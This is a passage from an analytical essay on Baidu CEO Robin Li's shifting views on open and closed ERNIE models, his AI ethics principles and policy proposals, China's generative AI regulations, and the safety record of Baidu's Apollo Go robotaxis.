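Li's stated reason for opening ERNIE was that open models spread faster. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, put more weight on competition, saying that Baidu had been vocal against open source until DeepSeek and others showed that open models could be as competitive and reliable as proprietary ones. The two explanations are compatible, but Su's better explains the timing, because open models also spread faster in 2024, when Li dismissed them. By February 2025 a good free alternative existed, and ERNIE Bot had far fewer users than its Chinese rivals.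 A developer in that position gives up little by opening its models, because it would not have earned much by keeping them closed.

The release probably did not win Baidu the attention it wanted. More than a year later, 雷峰网 still described ERNIE as a project that had started early but had a smaller presence than people expected.

### Which ERNIE models Baidu has opened

Baidu continued to release closed models alongside open ones. ERNIE 5.0 was proprietary at its launch in November 2025, as VentureBeat (2025) reported, although Baidu had just released another open variant of ERNIE 4.5. ERNIE 5.1 followed in May 2026. Baidu did not publish the weights of either model, according to The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs*. In November 2026, it opened two versions of ERNIE 5.5 Flash.

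| Model | Launch | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | March 2025 | up to 424 billion, 47 billion active | open since 30 June 2025, Apache 2.0 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | November 2025 | about 2.4 trillion, under 3% active | closed |
| ERNIE 5.1 | May 2026 | about a third of ERNIE 5.0's | closed |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | 5 November 2026 | 280 billion, 14 billion active | open from launch, separate licence |
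| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 11 November 2026 | 280 billion, 14 billion active | open since 24 November 2026, Apache 2.0 |

Flash Base is the model after its initial training, for developers who want to train it further. Flash Preview has had extra training in programming, office work and acting as an agent. Baidu first sold access to Flash Preview through its cloud, and TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) reported a plan to release the weights later. Baidu released them 13 days after the launch, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).

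By late November, Baidu had not announced an ERNIE 5.5 model bigger than Flash, and its own list of models had nothing above Flash in that series. Developers usually give the name "Flash" to the faster, cheaper member of a family, which could suggest that Baidu is holding back a bigger one. Li said on 12 November that the company would keep investing in more advanced foundation models, 可 reports. He did not say whether it would open them. The same day, Baidu launched two specialised ERNIE models for business customers through its cloud service.

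So far, Baidu has opened the cheaper models of the newer generations and kept the largest closed. Li's argument about money still partly holds, because the closed models can still earn a premium. Opening the cheaper models also suits a company that wants to sell computing power and agents. If most of the value lies in applications, as Li says, cheap models help anyone who sells the computing power they run on or the products built with them. His argument for putting applications first has therefore always supported opening models more than closing them.

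Baidu's explanation for Flash Base reads almost like a reply to Li's 2024 argument that companies couldn't build on the shoulders of giants by downloading a set of parameters. In *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), Baidu says that releasing the weights lets developers "choose for themselves where to take the model next". It hopes to spare them the cost of large-scale pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Li had complained of that waste in 2023. An open model reduces it at least as well as a closed one, because a company that needs its own version can start from somebody else's model.

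In the TIME interview in late 2025, Li took a middle position. He told Campbell that what companies call open source is really "open weight", and that he did not see it as the key to creating value. The first remark repeats his comparison with Linux and is still correct. The second is close to his July 2024 statement that a foundation model without applications is worthless, whether it is open or closed. He had given up the claim that a business loses by choosing an open model, which would have been hard to defend while Baidu was offering open models to businesses.

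### Whether the gap widened

In his September talk, Li went beyond open models and predicted that the differences between models would grow, because only some companies would keep investing for years. *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S* (Sun, 2024) presented this as a forecast that China would fall further behind OpenAI, but in the transcript Li is talking about models in general.

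The early evidence went against him on both points. Bank of China (2025) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the gap between the best model and the tenth best shrank from 12% to 5%. The index also found that the best closed model led the best open one by about 8% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025 on a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the most capable ones by about three months on average.

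Li had warned that test scores make weak models look better than they are, because developers prepare for the tests. Votes are harder to prepare for, but voters may reward a pleasant style and seldom set a task that takes all day, so the true gap may be larger than these figures. Even so, three months is half the lead Li described in September, when he said that a company that always stays six months ahead of its competitors wins, with perhaps 70% of the market.

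Open models can also fall further behind in what they can do even if they stay the same number of months behind closed ones. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *D* months, an open model that is *L* months behind can handle tasks 2^(−*L*/*D*) times as long as the leader's. With a lag of three months and a doubling time of 7.2 months, that is 75% of the leader's length. At the 3.6 months that METR measured in November 2026, it is 56%, so when the best closed model could complete 27-hour tasks, the open one would reach about 15 hours. The calculation is rough, since Epoch's estimate is a year older than METR's and rests on different tests, but it is the best argument for Li's prediction.

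In April 2024 Li said, correctly, that the best models in China and the United States were all closed, and the leading American models still are. But being closed doesn't make a model one of the best. In May 2026 the preview of ERNIE 5.1 ranked 13th on a leaderboard built from users' votes. It scored 1,476 points, and the first-place model, a version of Anthropic's Claude, scored 1,503. On the usual reading of such scores, voters would prefer Claude's answer about 54% of the time. Baidu reported that ERNIE 5.1 beat DeepSeek's V4 Pro on some tests of agents, but The Decoder pointed out that outsiders could not verify Baidu's figures without the model's weights.

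### The argument Li did not make

Many people who want powerful models kept closed are worried about safety. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Once the developer has published the weights, it can't get them back, and anyone with a modest budget can train away the model's refusals. People who fear that a future model might escape human control have another reason to keep the weights closed, because nobody could switch off every copy of a published model.

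Li used none of this in his 2024 speeches on open and closed models. He came closest in July, when he said that companies using open models had to do their own "security alignment", the training that makes a model behave safely. He listed it as one of the tasks left to companies that receive only a model's parameters. The comment in Liu's article that openness reduces Meta's control over security is Liu's, not Li's. A strong open model from DeepSeek would have increased any worry Li had about misuse, but his reasons were all about cost, quality and revenue, so the model's low cost and high quality were enough to change his mind.

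## Ethics principles, policy proposals and driverless taxis

Li did not cite safety in his case for closed models, although he had put it first among his AI principles in 2018. He also spent ten years on a body that advises the Chinese government, and his company runs driverless taxis that need a regulator's permission in most places, so he has had to deal with regulation in practice.

### The four principles

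In May 2018, at the Big Data Expo in Guiyang, Li proposed four principles of AI ethics, which Baidu (2023) repeated in an English press release. The highest principle is that AI should be "safe and controllable". AI should also give people more equal access to technology and abilities, help them learn and grow "instead of surpassing and replacing mankind", and ultimately bring them more freedom and possibilities.

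Outsiders could check whether Baidu follows the safety principle if it included numbers, such as a maximum crash rate for a car or a limit on how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but Li gave none. Equal access is easier to measure, by price and by who uses the product, and Baidu moved towards it in 2025 when it made ERNIE Bot free. It is hard to imagine evidence that a product had failed to bring "more freedom", so that principle doesn't exclude any product.

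The promise not to replace people is specific enough to break. Read literally, it rules out driverless taxis, which replace drivers, and AGI as Li defined it in 2024, a computer that is sometimes smarter than a human. In a March 2019 speech to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body, Li said he expected machines to replace people in driving cars, diagnosing illnesses, teaching and testing products, according to China Daily's *AI ethics to come into focus as technology develops* (2019). Li may have intended the promise to mean only that AI should not replace humanity as a whole, but then it does not protect taxi drivers from being replaced.

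Baidu took six years to turn the principles into a detailed policy. EOS, a firm that presses companies on behalf of large investors, first asked Baidu to publish AI principles in 2019, according to its case study *Baidu* (2025). Baidu set up a technology ethics committee in November 2023 and published its "AI Ethics Measures" in August 2024. EOS welcomed the measures but suggested that Baidu also describe "no-go" areas, meaning uses of AI it considers too risky. In his 2019 speech, Li had similarly urged China to help write global principles and "identify the restricted areas".

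Baidu has made promises to outside groups too. In 2018 it became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an international group of companies and charities that studies good practice, but let its membership lapse in 2020. It also backed the 2019 *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, under which developers should make systems more traceable and auditable. In December 2024 it joined 16 other Chinese companies in signing safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China. The companies promised to test their models for dangers before release and be more open about safety. The commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty.

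### Privacy for convenience

Li made his best-known remark on ethics at the China Development Forum in Beijing on 26 March 2018, two months before the Guiyang speech. He said Chinese people were less sensitive about privacy and in many cases would trade it for convenience, safety or efficiency. Pandaily's *Baidu CEO* (2018) gives a milder version, in which consumers are often willing to allow the use of certain data "under the premise of privacy protection".

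Many Chinese internet users were furious. They said they had never agreed to such a trade, because they had no real choice when an app wouldn't run without access to their phone's contacts. Baidu was in a weak position to argue, since a consumer council in Jiangsu province had recently sued it over the permissions its apps required and dropped the case only after Baidu changed them. Li may have been right about how people behaved, but their behaviour was weak evidence of what they wanted.

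He was more careful in the 2019 speech, warning that companies could misuse personal and behavioural data and that people needed to "think early" about it. When China tightened its data laws in 2021, he told investors that the new rules were unlikely to affect Baidu's business much, according to 阿思達克's *百度(09888.HK)李彥宏:4年後自動駕駛成本比人低*.

### What Li asked the government for

A CPPCC member can submit a proposal on any public matter. The conference's proposals committee reviews each proposal and passes those it accepts to the responsible ministry, which must reply to the member in writing but does not have to do what the member asks. The CPPCC has no legislative or administrative power, as The China Project's *Beijing reshuffles advisory body ahead of Two Sessions conclave in March* notes. Members do get publicity and a formal answer from officials who might otherwise ignore them.

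Li was a member from 2013 until early 2023. His most ambitious proposal was the "China Brain" of 2015. Perez reports in *'China brain' project seeks military funding as Baidu makes artificial intelligence plans* that Li wanted a state project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme. It would cover human-machine interaction, data analysis, automated driving, medical diagnosis, drones and robots, for both military and civilian use. He said the army was welcome to join because it had money and a huge demand for new technology. Like the American "Manhattan Project" he later described to Campbell, his plan was a national effort to lead the world in AI, but it aimed at useful products rather than AGI.

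In 2016 China approved a "China Brain Project", but it is mainly a neuroscience programme. Li got something closer to his request in early 2017, when the government chose Baidu to lead a national laboratory for deep learning.

*Harness AI to help tackle tough issues, says Baidu's Li* (He, 2017) reports that Li asked that March for preferential policies for AI, including data sharing and project support, and wanted the technology used to find lost children and ease traffic. In July the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* made AI a national priority and promised to build a "first-mover advantage". Bloomberg later wrote that Li had championed policies that Beijing went on to adopt. That is true of making AI a national priority, but most of China's technology industry wanted this too, and officials were already promoting AI.

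Li's 2019 proposals covered ethics, transport and electronic medical records, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Tech Titans Bring AI, 5G to the Table at ‘Two Sessions’* (2019). On ethics, he wanted government departments to bring together researchers, companies, users and the public to write guidelines. Three months later a national expert committee issued eight governance principles, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) published in English. They include "safe and controllable", the phrase Li had used in Guiyang, and "agile governance". But the government had already scheduled the work Li was asking for. The 2017 plan had set 2020 as the date for ethical standards in some fields, and the committee's announcement describes drafting the principles as its main task for the year.

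In 2021 Li called for China to speed up the commercial use of driverless cars, which he said would ease congestion and help cut carbon emissions (Ouyang, 2021, *Baidu's Li makes a case for using tech to sustain innovation*). Baidu stood to gain more from this proposal than from any of his others. In 2022 Wuhan and Chongqing allowed the company to charge for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel.

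In January 2023 Li and other internet executives were no longer on the list of members, and chip researchers and engineers took many of the seats. Bloomberg read this as a sign that Beijing still distrusted private technology companies. Li therefore had no seat when officials wrote China's first rules for chatbots a few months later.

### The rules for ERNIE Bot

China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than a month after Baidu launched ERNIE Bot. It issued the final "interim measures" with six other government bodies, and they took effect on 15 August. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt systems that a company uses only internally or for research.

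A provider must use lawfully obtained training data, get consent for personal information and label generated images and video. Its service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that threatens state power or national unity. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must remove it, correct the model and report it. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm.

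The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could honestly do. The final version requires them only to take "effective measures" to improve accuracy. Regulators had listened to the industry, regardless of whether Li had a seat in the CPPCC.

Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to everyone on 31 August, five and a half months after launching it by invitation only. Several rivals received approval at the same time, so the wait removed much of Baidu's advantage from launching first. But the measures gave every company a legal way to reach the public.

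Li supported the rules while they were still in draft. China Daily (2023) reports that at a conference in Qufu in June, he called legal frameworks and ethical standards vital. He wanted to put risk prevention first, through mechanisms that left room for experiment and correction. He later told Campbell that not much happened in China when American opinion leaders called for a six-month delay in early 2023. China did not talk a lot about regulating AI, he said, but it did have regulations guiding it.

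Those regulations deal mostly with the content a model may produce. A chatbot could pass a test for forbidden content and still be easy to use for hacking, so approval under them is weak evidence that ERNIE is "safe and controllable" in the sense that concerns people outside China.

### Half a step behind

Campbell asked Li in late 2025 whether the United States should regulate AI more, as China had. Li agreed there should be guardrails, but said the technology was moving so fast that rules could easily damage innovation. He did not expect regulators to understand it better than the developers of foundation models. "You want to regulate it, a half step back, watch how it evolves," he said. He said a rule introduced half a step early would be a "speed bump".

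Li had seen this approach work with self-driving cars. In July 2017 he rode through Beijing in one of Baidu's and showed the trip live at a company conference. No rule allowed the test, the traffic police investigated, and Baidu got a ticket. By the end of the year Beijing had issued rules for testing such cars on public roads. The officials who wrote them had real cars to look at, and nobody had been harmed in the meantime.

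Watching how a technology evolves before writing rules for it is sensible only if people can recover from the first serious accident. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, or its developer loses control of it, a rule written afterwards comes too late. Li's wish for faster progress has the same problem, because some harms cannot be undone.

Rapid AI progress makes this worse. China's 2023 measures went from draft to law in four months, which is very quick. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, even a regulator that moved that fast and started drafting as soon as it saw a problem would finish when models could do tasks twice as long. Li treats rapid progress as a reason to hold back, but it is also a reason to start early.

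Li's point about expertise has a similar weakness. Developers know more than regulators, but a government can require them to report test results and accidents. Officials would not need to predict the technology correctly to write such a rule, and the reports would help them write the later rules that Li says he wants.

Li came closest to addressing the worry about irreversible harm in May 2023, when he said that the greatest danger to humanity was stagnation, not the uncertainty that innovation brings (China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023)). At the APEC summit in November 2026, he said that countries should not stop moving forward because of risks, but should use policy to keep them as low as possible, 澎湃新闻 reports. Neither remark addresses mistakes that nobody can correct. In 2019 he had told the CPPCC that AI would bring "irreversible changes", which was one of his reasons for wanting faster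 ethics research.

Li has a better reply, which is that delay can also do irreversible harm. At the 2018 forum he complained that 500 people died in car accidents every day without much public concern, while the whole world worried about a single accident involving Uber. One of Uber's self-driving test cars had just killed a woman in Arizona. If driverless cars are much safer than people, then every year of unnecessary caution leads to more deaths. How good this argument is depends on how safe the cars are.

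### Apollo Go

Apollo Go had taken more than two million orders by January 2023 and was running in about 22 cities by late 2025. It works with Uber and Lyft abroad. By November 2026 it was expanding in Dubai and testing in London and Hong Kong, and Li used the APEC summit to ask more governments to allow commercial service, according to 东方财富网's *百度集团董事长李彦宏：AI的最终价值在应用层，期待更多APEC经济体开放Robotaxi商业化运营* (2026).

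Baidu's robotaxi service developed under the kind of regulation that Li says he doesn't want. He told Campbell that in China a self-driving car may not use the road until a rule permits it, while in the United States it may do so unless a rule forbids it. (He added, wrongly, that Texas and Georgia had no regulation of robotaxis at all. Both have laws on automated vehicles, and Texas passed one in 2025 that requires driverless operators to get state authorisation.) Chinese cities let Baidu start on limited roads with a safety driver in the car, then let it remove the driver and add roads as the service built a record. Baidu needed permission at every stage and still built one of the world's largest robotaxi fleets. Li finds this process slow, and in a March 2025 article for People's Daily Online he wrote that driverless cars needed to move beyond regional pilots.

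Li told the APEC audience that more than a million people die on the world's roads each year and that driverless technology is about ten times as safe as a human driver. He gave no source for the second figure. Baidu had said in 2024 that its cars' rate of insurance claims was one-fourteenth that of human drivers, so he may have been rounding down from a similar figure. The low claim rate is encouraging, but it is the company's own figure, and most claims are for minor damage.

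Deaths are much harder to measure because they are rare. If a fleet drives *N* kilometres without killing anyone, one can be 95% confident only that its death rate is below about 3/*N*. Suppose human drivers are involved in one death per 100 million kilometres, slightly worse than the American average. A fleet ten times as safe would have one per billion, and it would need to drive three billion kilometres without a death to demonstrate this. If Chinese roads are five times as deadly, it would still need 600 million. In late 2025 Baidu put its total at about 240 million kilometres, many of them driven with a safety driver on board. So even if Apollo Go had killed no one by then, its record could not have shown that it was ten times less likely than human drivers to kill someone.

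A fair comparison would also have to cover the same kinds of road, since robotaxis mostly drive at city speeds in places their operator has mapped. Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes its crashes with the distance driven and a human benchmark for the same cities. If Li wants other governments to open their roads, publishing similar figures would help him more than repeating the "ten times" claim.

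The known accidents are mostly minor. In July 2024 an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian in Wuhan, and Baidu said the person had been crossing against the light. In August 2025 another Apollo Go car drove into a construction pit in Chongqing, but its passenger was unhurt. A careful human would probably have seen the pit, but engineers can study and fix this sort of failure.

A different kind of failure occurred in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when many of the cars stopped in traffic and left passengers stranded. The police blamed a system fault. Human drivers may make more mistakes than a good robotaxi, but they don't all make the same mistake at once. An average crash rate is a poor measure of this risk, which grows with fleet size, so a city that has had no trouble with a few hundred cars can't be sure it will have none with ten thousand.

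On the 2021 earnings call, Li proposed a stricter test than watching from half a step behind. He said that testing had never produced a serious accident, and that Baidu would make sure its robotaxis were safer than human drivers before it offered them to the public. His "highest principle" seems to require this kind of proof before launch. A cautious regulator would ask for roughly the same thing, but under Li's proposal Baidu itself would judge whether its cars were safe enough.

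His forecasts for driverless cars have been more accurate than his forecasts for open models. In March 2018 he said that they would be on public roads within five years, according to Caixin Global's *Driverless Cars to Operate on Public Roads In Next Few Years* (2018), and the permits in Wuhan and Chongqing came seven months before that deadline. He also promised a driverless minibus within about four months, and Yicai Global (2018) reported that it was unveiled that July without a steering wheel or driver's seat. The robotaxi trial he announced for Changsha in 2019 began that September, with safety drivers.

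Li said in 2021 that robotaxis would cost less to run than taxis with human drivers by 2025. In late 2025 he told Campbell that Baidu could make money on each car in most of the world's cities. That is not quite the same claim, since a robotaxi can make money without costing less to run than a taxi with a human driver.

It is too early to judge Li's boldest forecasts. Pekingnology reported in early 2023 that he expected smart transport to make limits on buying and driving cars unnecessary in China by 2027, and traffic jams to be basically gone by 2032. Better traffic lights and smoother driving would help reduce congestion. But if robotaxis become as cheap as he hopes, people will take more trips in them, including some they would otherwise have taken by bus, and this would add to traffic.
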